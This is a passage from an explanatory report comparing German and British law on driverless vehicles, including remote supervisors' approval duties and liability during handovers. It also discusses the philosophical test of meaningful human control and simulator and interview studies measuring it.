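The weakness is that the vehicle has to detect its own difficulty. Waymo's cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes because the ADS did not always recognise that the lanes were closed. A German supervisor would have had no signal to respond to in such a case. The ordinance deals with this danger before the vehicle goes into service. The vehicle has to recognise roadworks and police signals, and the tests for its permit must be capable of showing that it is safer than vehicles driven by people. The KBA must revoke the permit if it can no longer rule out danger to life or limb. Protection against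 hazards the vehicle does not detect therefore comes almost entirely from engineers and regulators rather than the supervisor.

### A lorry and a solid line

Suppose a driverless shuttle with two passengers comes up behind a delivery lorry blocking its lane. If there were a free lane in the same direction, the shuttle would have to change lanes by itself. But this road has one lane each way with a solid line between them, so the shuttle cannot pass without crossing the line.

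1. The shuttle stops behind the lorry, enters a minimal risk condition and turns on its hazard lights.
2. It alerts the supervisor and proposes a manoeuvre, for example to cross the line, pass the lorry at 15 km/h and return to its lane after 30 m. It sends data with the proposal. The law does not prescribe a format, but live images, the width of the gap and the visible length of the oncoming lane would be an obvious minimum.
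3. The supervisor speaks to the passengers and finds out what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary.
4. The supervisor judges the scene. Is the lorry parked, or is it the last vehicle in a queue at a red light? Is someone unloading on the side where the shuttle would pass? Is anybody directing traffic?
5. The supervisor releases the manoeuvre, refuses it or specifies another.
6. The shuttle checks the manoeuvre against current traffic and waits for a gap. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, it must not carry it out.
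7. The supervisor documents the result of the inquiry, and the shuttle stores the time of the release.

To get the shuttle past the lorry, the supervisor must decide to make an exception to the rule about the line, and the ADS must decide when it is safe to move. The ADS controls every movement. Under the ordinance, the autonomous driving function remains responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre safely, or for not carrying it out, even after the supervisor has released the manoeuvre.

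This arrangement protects against some mistakes better than others. The shuttle can still wait for an oncoming motorcycle that the supervisor overlooks. But if the supervisor wrongly believes that the lorry is parked, the shuttle may be unable to detect the mistake, as with the school bus in Austin, and could end up in the oncoming lane beside a moving queue.

### If no approval comes

The shuttle stays where it is. Neither the bill nor the ordinance sets a time after which it may cross the line by itself. If the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, only the supervisor can end the minimal risk condition, so the shuttle would apparently have to wait for the supervisor even if the lorry drove off.

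That could be a serious problem in an event like the San Francisco power cut, when most of the stopped cars eventually continued by themselves. In a German fleet without conventional controls, a supervisor would have to make a decision for every vehicle that had entered a minimal risk condition. Engineers can reduce the number of such cases. For example, a shuttle that waits behind a lorry for a minute still has lawful ways to continue, so it arguably does not have to enter a minimal risk condition immediately.

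If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic or its smooth flow, the keeper's staff must have it removed from the road immediately. They may investigate afterwards using the stored data. Removal can take a while because somebody has to get there. A person standing outside may steer the vehicle by remote control only at walking pace and from no more than 6 metres away. To drive it faster, the person needs a driver's seat. The same rules apply if a defect caused the stop, since a person must then drive the vehicle until the defect is fixed.

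The inquiry before a restart would be a valuable safeguard after a collision, but it might not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco in 2023. Cruise's car moved off to pull over, and German law also allows a vehicle to drive to a safer place on its way to a minimal risk condition. The duty to investigate begins only once the vehicle has arrived.

### California and the United Nations

Germany's driverless-vehicle law does not cover remote driving. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no remote driving" as a principle, and Bundesregierung's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* explains that only the vehicle's own functions steer it. The ministry drafted separate rules for cars that a person steers from elsewhere. The November 2024 draft, published by the European Commission (2024), does not change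 the sections on autonomous vehicles.

California's rules for automated vehicles cover both remote driving and remote assistance. The state approved the latest version in April 2026. Its 2018 rules for driverless testing already required a communication link to a remote operator with the right class of licence, and required the company to monitor each test vehicle's status continuously. This monitoring requirement is closer to Germany's approach to testing than to its rules for regular service.

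The UN's new rules on automated driving systems (ADS), which take effect in January 2027, govern vehicle approval, so individual countries still largely decide which licences and degrees remote staff need. The proposed accompanying guidance and the German ordinance both leave the driving to the ADS, but the ordinance goes further by specifying who must approve a manoeuvre and requiring a record of why the vehicle stopped.

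### Whether approval becomes routine

A supervisor who has released hundreds of sensible manoeuvres may stop examining them, and would then satisfy the law without exercising any judgement. Refusing a manoeuvre also creates more work than releasing it, because the supervisor is left with a stuck vehicle and impatient passengers.

The law keeps approvals rare for each vehicle. The ordinance allows a vehicle to need the supervisor "only in exceptional situations", and a vehicle that constantly asked for help would not meet the requirement to handle its task alone. A supervisor may still have to give approvals often, because the provisions on staffing set no maximum number of vehicles per person.

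Suppose each vehicle needs one release in ten hours of driving, and each release takes four minutes, including the call to the passengers and the record:

| Vehicles per supervisor | Releases per hour | Share of working time | Releases in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 7% | 8 |
| 30 | 3 | 20% | 24 |
| 100 | 10 | 67% | 80 |
| 150 | 15 | 100% | 120 |

Suppose a supervisor oversees 30 vehicles and each requests approval once every ten hours. Requests are then exceptional for any one vehicle, but the supervisor gets one every 20 minutes, or about 5,000 in a year of 220 shifts. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, about five a year will be, and a supervisor who approved everything would still be right 99.9% of the time. About one request in five would also arrive while the supervisor was dealing with another. These figures are invented, and the real workload depends on how often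 vehicles ask and how long a careful check takes.

The authorities have some leverage over staffing. To get an operating area approved, the keeper must prove that somebody can deactivate the vehicles and approve manoeuvres there at all times. If that is no longer guaranteed, the authorities must withdraw their approval. They could reasonably ask a keeper to show that the supervisors can cope with a busy evening or a power cut, and set a ratio of supervisors to vehicles as a condition.

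Detecting careless approval is harder. The bill requires the keeper to store the number and times of releases. It does not list refusals separately, though some may appear among the commands sent to the vehicle. Without a full record of refusals, an authority cannot tell whether a supervisor refuses one proposal in 50 or none. Even a low refusal rate would not by itself show carelessness, since the vehicle may be making good proposals.

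A keeper could measure a supervisor's attention by mixing simulated requests that propose unsafe manoeuvres in with the real ones. One a week would give about 50 tests a year, enough to distinguish a supervisor who catches nine in ten from one who catches half. The interface could also make it harder to approve a manoeuvre without looking, if it showed the proposed path only after the supervisor had stated what the lorry was doing.

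The German rules make routine approval less likely than a simple approval button would, mainly because the vehicle has to stop first and the supervisor has to investigate, but they do not prevent it. Much depends on how many vehicles an authority lets one person supervise and whether anyone checks that supervisors sometimes refuse.

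## British law: who answers for the driving and who for everything else

The German rules centre on what a driverless vehicle and its supervisor must do. British lawmakers started with the question of who should answer when a car that is driving itself speeds, runs a red light or kills someone. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) sets out their scheme for England, Wales and Scotland, though most of it has yet to be implemented. The Act builds on the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the final report of a four-year review by two public bodies that advise on law reform.

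### Three legal roles

The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle that passes the Act's self-driving test. To pass, the vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and circumstances that the authorisation specifies. It travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so as to intervene immediately.

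A car that needs a safety driver does not count as self-driving under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act would not have protected Uber's operator in Tempe from prosecution, because her job was to watch the road.

The authorisation classes each self-driving feature as one that needs a person in the car who could take control or one that does not. The Act divides responsibility among three roles:

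| Role | Who fills it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The company that puts the vehicle forward, such as its manufacturer or software developer | The vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test |
| User-in-charge | The person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving | Being ready to take over, and duties other than driving |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | A company that oversees journeys without such a person | Detecting and responding to problems during the journey |

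One company may be both entity and operator. In either role it must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. An entity needs sound finances because, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), it has to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and pay any penalties.

The Law Commissions recommended a licensed operator for every vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge, including privately owned ones. A family that sent its empty car to collect someone from the station would need an operator to oversee the trip. Under the Act, anyone who uses a vehicle that has no one able to control it and no licensed oversight commits an offence, unless they could not reasonably have known. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

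### What the person in the driving seat still answers for

Part 2 of the Act makes the user-in-charge immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the vehicle drives. These include dangerous driving, speeding and running a red light, according to Solicitors Journal's *Report proposes 'users-in-charge' of self-driving cars should not be liable*.

The user-in-charge counts as the driver for every other purpose. She must have insurance, keep the car roadworthy and make sure children wear seat belts. The Law Commissions also discuss loading, parking and duties after an accident under this heading. She needs a driving licence, must be within the alcohol and drug limits, and has to stay awake in the driving seat. She may watch a film on the car's built-in screen but may not use a mobile phone.

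This division is sensible because a person who is legally allowed to look away from the road cannot prevent the car from speeding, but she can check a child's belt before setting off.

Some failures fall between the two categories, such as a badly packed roof rack that drops its load while the car is driving itself. The Act therefore makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the feature was switched on. If a tyre in good condition bursts an hour later, the user has not committed this offence.

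The Law Commissions considered whether a user-in-charge should have to respond to a burst tyre or another obvious problem even if the car did not ask her to. They noted that the SAE scheme and German law both expect something similar from a Level 3 driver, but concluded that a user-in-charge should have no duty to respond without a transition demand. This avoids disputes about what a person reading an email ought to have noticed. It also means that someone who sees a hazard the car has missed has no duty under the Commissions' scheme to take over.

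The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or the position of a stationary car after the user-in-charge has voluntarily left it. She also loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself outside its authorised conditions, or knows that somebody else has.

### How immunity ends

A transition demand starts a transition period, during which the car must continue to drive itself safely and legally. The car must signal when the period ends, and must deal safely with a person who has not taken over. Her legal position depends on when the offence occurs:

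| Time of the offence | Is she immune? |
|---|---|
| Before any demand | Yes |
| During the transition period, with the car still driving | Yes |
| After she has taken control | Only if the offence results from something the car did earlier, and not also from her driving below the standard of a careful and competent driver |
| After the period has ended without a response | No, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her not taking over |

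Taking over early can therefore expose a person to legal liability. If she takes the wheel after two seconds and hits a barrier a second later, a court may have to decide whether a careful driver could have avoided it. If she had left the car to drive, she would have been immune. The experiments on takeover times suggest this could matter, since people can take the controls before they understand what is happening on the road.

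The length of the period is also unsettled. The Act requires only that it be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The Department for Transport asked in its call for evidence whether to set a minimum, like the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157. It noted that the draft of the newer UN regulation left it to the manufacturer to justify the length.

### A speeding offence during self-driving

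Suppose an authorised car drives itself past a speed camera at 58 mph, where roadworks have lowered the limit to 50. The software missed the temporary sign, and the person in the driving seat was reading on the built-in screen.

Under criminal law, she is not guilty of speeding, but she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at that moment. She will probably need the car's records to prove it. The Act does not transfer the speeding offence to the company.

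The self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the car's speed. A single traffic infraction allows the minister to restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the entity's agreement, though a milder response is more likely for one missed sign. SCL's *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project* describes a regulator who works with the entity to stop the problem recurring and can also impose sanctions, including fines and orders to comply. If the entity misled the regulator about safety, as Cruise did in the United States, it could face prosecution.

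**Civil:** Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, so there is no claim for compensation.

### A crash after an ignored transition demand

Suppose instead that the car meets heavy rain on a motorway and issues a transition demand with a 10-second period. The person in the seat notices but does nothing, assuming the car will cope. When the period ends, the car slows, turns on its hazard lights and stops in its lane. Five seconds later a van runs into it, and the van's driver is badly hurt.

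Her immunity ended with the transition period, so prosecutors can charge her with a driving offence. The Department for Transport says she becomes responsible for the vehicle's driving behaviour from that point, but the Act is more limited. The law applies to her as it would to a driver who acted as she did, except that a court may not treat the car's behaviour as her doing if it was not. A prosecution would therefore have to rest on her failure to take the wheel. That may be enough, since a driver who did nothing on a motorway would be easy to charge with dangerous driving.

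She could keep her immunity in two ways. She could prove that the car never issued a proper demand, for instance because the warning sound failed. Or she could argue that the car handled her failure to respond unsafely, perhaps by stopping in its lane when it should have reached the hard shoulder. For this second argument, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. Prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

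The regulator can examine whether the demand to take over was noticeable, whether the user had long enough to respond, and whether the car stopped safely. If the car failed to meet any of these requirements, the entity faces sanctions whether or not a court convicts the user. Independent inspectors may also investigate to establish the cause without assigning blame.

In civil law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 lets someone injured by a car that was driving itself claim from the car's insurer without proving that anybody was at fault. An injured driver who was following too closely might get less. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Law Commissions identified problems with how product liability law treats software, which could complicate that recovery, but did not think the law had to be reformed before the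 cars were introduced. If a court found that the car was no longer driving itself, the injured person would have to show that the car's user was negligent, though the user's motor insurance should still cover the claim.

### Who chose the careful and competent driver

The Act requires a statement of safety principles, which the minister must consider when judging whether a vehicle drives safely. Their aim must be to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

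The Law Commissions had consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The commissions recommended that the law require the minister to publish a standard, rather than choosing one themselves.

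Legal and engineering expertise could not have settled this disagreement about acceptable risk, and some of the people who bear the risk, such as pedestrians, may never ride in an automated vehicle. So Parliament wrote a minimum into the Act and left ministers to decide whether to require more. Both Houses must approve the first statement, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle before it takes effect. Revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

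In June 2026 the department proposed the minimum, a level equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers. It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, that the new UN regulation used the same benchmark, and that extra requirements would delay the safety benefits. In a 2025 call for evidence, some respondents had called that level unambitious for machines so capable. When an earlier government proposed the same level, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

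The draft describes how a car should behave but sets no maximum crash rate. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* lists the draft's ten principles, which include anticipating hazards, following instructions from emergency services and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. For the pilots, officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use.

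The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers, but this does not necessarily follow. An examiner might watch a car drive for a week without a mistake and never see it meet a closed freeway lane, where Waymo's cars repeatedly failed. The department must also assess the fleet's performance every year, and crash data would be a better check on this reasoning than another driving test.

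Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers who represent injured people, raise other objections in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*. They point out that the draft statement does not expressly cover data collection or monitoring, and they consider "being considerate around" vulnerable road users a weaker demand than the standard itself. The statement does not cover the handover from car to person, which the department intends to deal with in other rules.

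### What was in force in late 2026

No vehicle could yet be authorised, because Parliament had not approved the statement. Britain therefore had no users-in-charge, and nobody could rely on the immunity.

| Part of the scheme | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permits for passenger services | Available since spring 2026 |
| Restrictions on marketing | Regulations made, in force from 7 January 2027 |
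| Statement of safety principles | Consultation closed, parliamentary vote still to come |
| Authorisation, transition demands and operator licensing | Detailed regulations still to come |
| Full implementation | Planned for the second half of 2027 |

GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* reported that the government had promised to consult on the wider framework in the second half of 2026. By October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* gave the expected date as around the turn of the year, which leaves less time before the planned start.

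The marketing rules reserve words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for vehicles that the government has authorised or listed as able to drive themselves. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) does not include "Autopilot", the name at issue in *Benavides*, among its terms. A separate offence covers other marketing that is likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

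Companies can already apply to run driverless pilots under interim rules. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* sets out the approvals they need: a listing under the 2018 act, an order exempting the vehicle from certain construction and use rules, and a permit if they carry paying passengers. In London, Transport for London must also consent to the permit, but in October it had not yet published guidance on how it would decide.

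London's first public robotaxi service did not use this route. Uber and the British company Wayve launched it in September 2026 with cars licensed as private hire vehicles, which legally need a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Waymo plans to open its London service to the public in 2027, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*.

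### Clear protection for occupants, general duties for operators

The Act should largely protect occupants from blame for the software's driving. Passengers in a driverless taxi have no driving duties, and a user-in-charge is immune until the car asks her to drive. The protection is weaker around a handover, where it depends on a transition period that nobody has set yet. An innocent person may also struggle to prove that the car was driving if its records are missing or only the manufacturer can read them. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that insurers also need access to these records to know who or what was in control.

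The Act is much vaguer about operators' duties. It lets the minister license operators, with the objective that an operator should have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. It does not set a response time, a number of vehicles per worker or any qualifications for remote staff, whereas German law at least defines who may supervise and what that person must do. An operator whose staff took ten minutes to respond to a stopped car during a power cut could not tell from the Act whether it had broken the law.

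It makes sense to put such details in regulations because ministers can change them more quickly than an act as the technology develops. Pilot operators already have to submit operational, safety and incident management plans, but these may not be good enough. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found no convincing proposals for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency.

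The legal position of remote workers is the least certain. The immunity covers only a person inside the vehicle, so it would not protect a remote worker who wrongly told a British car that a school bus was inactive. The worker may not need immunity, because answering a car's question is not obviously driving. Part 2 of the Act does not settle whether it is, so a prosecutor could still charge the worker and let a court decide.

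## Meaningful human control: a general test and how it has been measured

German and British law assign duties to particular people, but someone can hold a legal role without much influence over what a car does. Meaningful human control is a philosophical test of whether people have the kind of control that makes it fair to hold them responsible. A system passes if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its conduct can be traced to a person who understands it and can answer for it.

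### From weapons to cars

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics argued that these weapons could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, and that letting a machine decide who dies is wrong however well it works. They also feared that after a war crime, courts might find nobody they could fairly hold responsible.

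Campaign groups such as Article 36 therefore demanded that people keep meaningful control over the use of force. Many scholars and policymakers accepted the principle, but engineers could not design for it because nobody had worked out in detail what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they called tracking and tracing, and began to apply them to self-driving cars.

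They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person with real influence over a machine may still lack the knowledge or mental capacity to use that influence well.

### Tracking

Both conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In their theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and would have responded to strong reasons to act differently. For example, a man with severe agoraphobia may recognise that he has a reason to help somebody in the street and still be unable to go outside. He is not to blame, because that reason cannot change what he does.

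Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to machines. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. It must also be able to respond correctly if the reasons or facts change. They give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

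A car could have the same fault. It might give way to every pedestrian during testing, but only because its software has learned to detect the painted stripes of a crossing rather than people. Testers would have to put a pedestrian on a road without stripes to find out.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons often enough for its purpose, but not every time, so designers need to set a threshold.

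### Tracing and responsibility gaps

A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash by the time it happens, but she is still responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision.

For an automated system, someone else may have made the earlier decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

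The same person must meet both halves of the condition. For example, engineers may know that a car cannot recognise some closed lanes, but assume that the operations staff are responsible for keeping it out of those lanes. The operations staff may accept that responsibility but wrongly believe that the car recognises every closed lane. This is a responsibility gap, in which several people contribute to a harm but none has the knowledge and control that would make it fair to hold them responsible.

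*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) lists four kinds of gap that Santoni de Sio distinguishes in later work: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The first three concern who deserves blame and who must explain what happened, either to the people affected or to the public. A gap in active responsibility exists before anything has gone wrong, when nobody sees preventing harm as their job.

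### Control without a hand on the wheel

In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), Santoni de Sio and colleagues base control mainly on how closely a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons. Engineers usually think of control as a causal link, such as a steering wheel or a remote stop button. In the paper's sense, legislators who set a speed limit have some control over every car that obeys it. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, road planners may be able to keep it under meaningful human control by adding a separate lane.

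Tracing does not require a driver either, because the person who understands the system and is responsible for it may be an engineer who has never been in the car.

Tracking failed in the Austin school bus incident. Legislators require traffic to stop so that children can cross safely, and the car and the remote worker together did not act on that reason. One failure does not prove that the system generally ignores it, especially as the car had stopped and asked for help. Tracing is harder to judge. The worker may not have known what the car would do after a "No", and the engineers who knew were not looking at the bus. The condition could still hold if somebody at Waymo understood the risk of a wrong answer and accepted responsibility for letting the car rely on the worker's answers, but the published accounts do not identify such a person.

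### When people's reasons conflict

A car often has to respond to several people who want different things. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders human reasons by how closely they influence a vehicle's behaviour. The most distant are values, such as safety. Next come norms, such as traffic law, then plans, such as getting to work, and finally immediate intentions, such as overtaking now.

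Kozlovski quotes a rule for choosing between nearer and more distant reasons. The vehicle should respond to a nearer reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distant one. If several reasons pass this test, the vehicle should respond to the nearest.

In their example, a driver called Lucy decides to steer her automated car herself, and the car lets her. A few minutes later she fails to slow down for an obstruction, so the car takes back control. Lucy is no longer driving, but on this account the car is still under human control because it is responding to a more distant reason, safety.

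Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented 18 experts on automated vehicles with a harder case. A passenger is on the way to an important meeting when her car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The oncoming lane is empty, but a solid double yellow line forbids crossing into it.

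The passenger wants to overtake, and the cyclist presumably wants to ride on without a car passing too close. Following the bicycle for 2 km delays the passenger by about two and a half minutes if the car would otherwise travel at 50 km/h. Under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rule, the car has to wait, because overtaking across the line would break a traffic norm. The rule also excludes squeezing past within the lane, because that would endanger the cyclist.

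The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about traffic law. Suryana and colleagues therefore propose letting a car depart from a rule, within limits, when following it would undermine an important value. This seems better than always giving priority to the more distant reason, which could leave a car stuck behind a parked lorry indefinitely. But someone still has to decide which exceptions are justified, as the technical supervisor does under German law.

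### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to test directly. In 2022 Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four more practical properties from them. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) summarise these properties in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. The right-hand column gives one possible check for each property.

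| Property | What it means for a car | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Engineers limit where and how the car drives on moral as well as technical grounds, and keep it within those limits | The company lists situations that the car must not handle alone. In a test of each, the car stops or obtains a decision from an authorised person |
| Compatible mental models | The people and the software have compatible pictures of the scene, of each other and of the car's limits | In test requests, remote workers predict what the car will do after each possible answer, and their predictions are correct |
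| Control matching responsibility | People have enough ability and authority to control the outcome | In unannounced drills at normal workload, staff prevent a set share of the failures they are responsible for catching |
| Actions linked to responsible people | Each action leads back to at least one person who knows they are responsible | For actions picked at random from the logs, the company names a person who accepted responsibility beforehand and can explain the decision |

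A moral operational design domain can also exclude reasons. Kozlovski suggests that it could keep a car from judging why a passenger has chosen a destination. The car would then take a gambling addict to a casino, even if the trip was a terrible idea.

The third property is a particular problem for Level 3 driving. Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018), in *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, counted 128 skills that drivers need for a European licence. A person uses almost none of them while a Level 3 system is driving. Given the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, Heikoop and Hagenzieker think it is misplaced to expect that person to drive normally after a handover.

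### A simulator study of 24 drivers

In May 2026 George and colleagues reported an experiment on whether drivers' behaviour shows how much control they feel they have. They recruited 13 men and 11 women, aged 23 to 36, from students and researchers at Delft University of Technology. The participants wore virtual reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back against their hands.

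On each drive they covered about 1.4 km of rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles while others approached in the opposite lane. They could steer but not brake or accelerate. After some practice, each participant did one drive without automation and eight with it, four in each of two modes:

- In **haptic shared control**, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel, so the driver could continuously correct the steering.
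- In **traded control**, the automation stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force. It gradually took over again after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

During every automated drive, the system steered towards a motorcycle without warning, as if it had not detected the motorcycle. The participants knew that the system might make such mistakes and that they had to intervene.

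The researchers measured how soon drivers reacted, how hard they steered, how strongly they and the automation pushed against each other, and how close they came to a collision. After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the vehicle understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. At the end, they described their experiences in their own words.

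With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, intervened more often, needed less force and stayed further in time from a collision than with traded control. They also gave higher ratings for control, their understanding of the car, cooperation, safety and trust, though George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. The differences in reaction time and number of interventions may be partly due to measurement, because the researchers registered a response in shared control when driver and automation pushed against each other, but in traded control when the driver took over the steering.

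The researchers had predicted 15 relationships between what drivers did and how they rated the drive. The data confirmed only one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. One other relationship was statistically significant, but it ran opposite to the prediction. Drivers felt more in control when they had reacted later. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like control.

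The automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, so it could not understand or adapt to the drivers. Even so, a well-tuned steering wheel can apparently make drivers feel understood by the system.

George and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence for the method rather than as findings about drivers in general. The participants were few and similar in age and background, nobody was in real danger, and each person drove for only about 14 minutes in the main trials. The study did not test the moral operational design domain, and it measured complex ideas such as responsibility with one question each. Asking drivers whether they feel responsible does not show whether investigators could trace a crash to the right person.

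### Interviews with Tesla users

Interviews can cover longer experience with real cars. In the 2023 study of 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, some described evading the hands-on-wheel check. Others used the systems in unsafe conditions because they were inexperienced or unsure of the systems' limits.

Mukherjee and colleagues interpret these interviews as evidence that meaningful human control had broken down. They argue that users relied on the system too much and intervened late because they could not understand how it made decisions. They call this a failure of tracking, but it fits tracing better, because tracking concerns whether the car responds to people's reasons, not whether people understand the car. They also point out that responsibility became unclear after dangerous events, which is another tracing problem.

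The interviews can reveal misunderstandings that a short simulator session would miss, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. George and colleagues add that the questions in earlier evaluations based on user interviews were not designed to measure meaningful human control. Those interviews therefore suggest where control is weak but cannot measure how weak it is.

### Which reasons are relevant?

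Someone must specify the "relevant reasons" before anyone can test whether a car responds to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that these reasons depend on the setting and on society's norms, so they say designers must first identify the people and reasons that matter. They would always require cars to comply with traffic law and sometimes with unwritten conventions, but not with one driver's peculiar reading of the rules. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that reasonable people and policymakers may disagree about which reasons a particular system should track.

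Their reply is fair, but it limits the test, because two inspectors could examine the same car and reach opposite conclusions unless a regulator had first decided which reasons count.

Some philosophers want a stricter standard. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons, meaning good reasons for an action, rather than whatever its users want. This would stop a car from helping its owner run over a neighbour's flower bed. Kozlovski objects that it might also make the car refuse a trip to a casino, which many people would find intrusive.

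Kozlovski's main objection is that even a complete list of good reasons may not settle what to do. If a passenger feels sick, for example, the car could stop at once on a narrow verge or drive two more minutes to a petrol station, and there may be good reasons for both without either being clearly better. Kozlovski suggests that systems could refer such cases to a person. If these cases are common, though, a fleet's remote staff could receive more questions than they can answer, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

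Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider meaningful human control necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient. They acknowledge that a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack may meet both conditions for such control.

### Would tracing create scapegoats?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the tracing condition requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame after an accident. A company therefore could not satisfy it merely by telling a junior employee that they are responsible for whatever the car does. Kozlovski applies this to the Tempe crash, arguing that arbitrarily naming the safety driver or a software engineer as responsible would not have been enough, because that person would have needed suitable training and a technically feasible way to act on the responsibility.

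Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also place duties on users and designers. A pilot, for example, should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. The designers must make that check reasonably easy, and if they don't, responsibility may trace back to them.

These replies work as a defence of the theory, but a company or a court can still misuse it. In the simulator study, drivers felt highly responsible in both modes. George and colleagues note that telling drivers they were responsible was enough to make them feel so, even though the system's limitations might have made it hard to act on that responsibility. They also cite Beckers and colleagues (2022), who found that people blame drivers of partially automated cars for crashes the drivers could not reasonably avoid.

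An employee's signature accepting responsibility is therefore weak evidence of tracing. An inspector should first establish whether the employee could have prevented the failure. If not, responsibility should move to whoever designed or approved the arrangement.

### Feeling in control and being in control

George and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may feel in control when they have little influence over what happens. Their data support this concern. They found no evidence that drivers who stayed further from a collision felt more in control, although 24 participants may have been too few to reveal a weak relationship.

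George and colleagues defend their method as a first attempt to compare perceptions with behaviour, not as proof that a system is under meaningful human control. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, also combined people's reports with measures of their interaction with robots. According to George and colleagues, Verhagen's team argued that objective measures are essential for establishing whether a system really supports human control.

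Drivers' perceptions are still useful because a driver who wrongly feels in control may not intervene in time, and one who feels that the car resists every correction may switch the system off. But before approving a design, a regulator should give more weight to how often drivers avoid the motorcycle than to how confident they feel.
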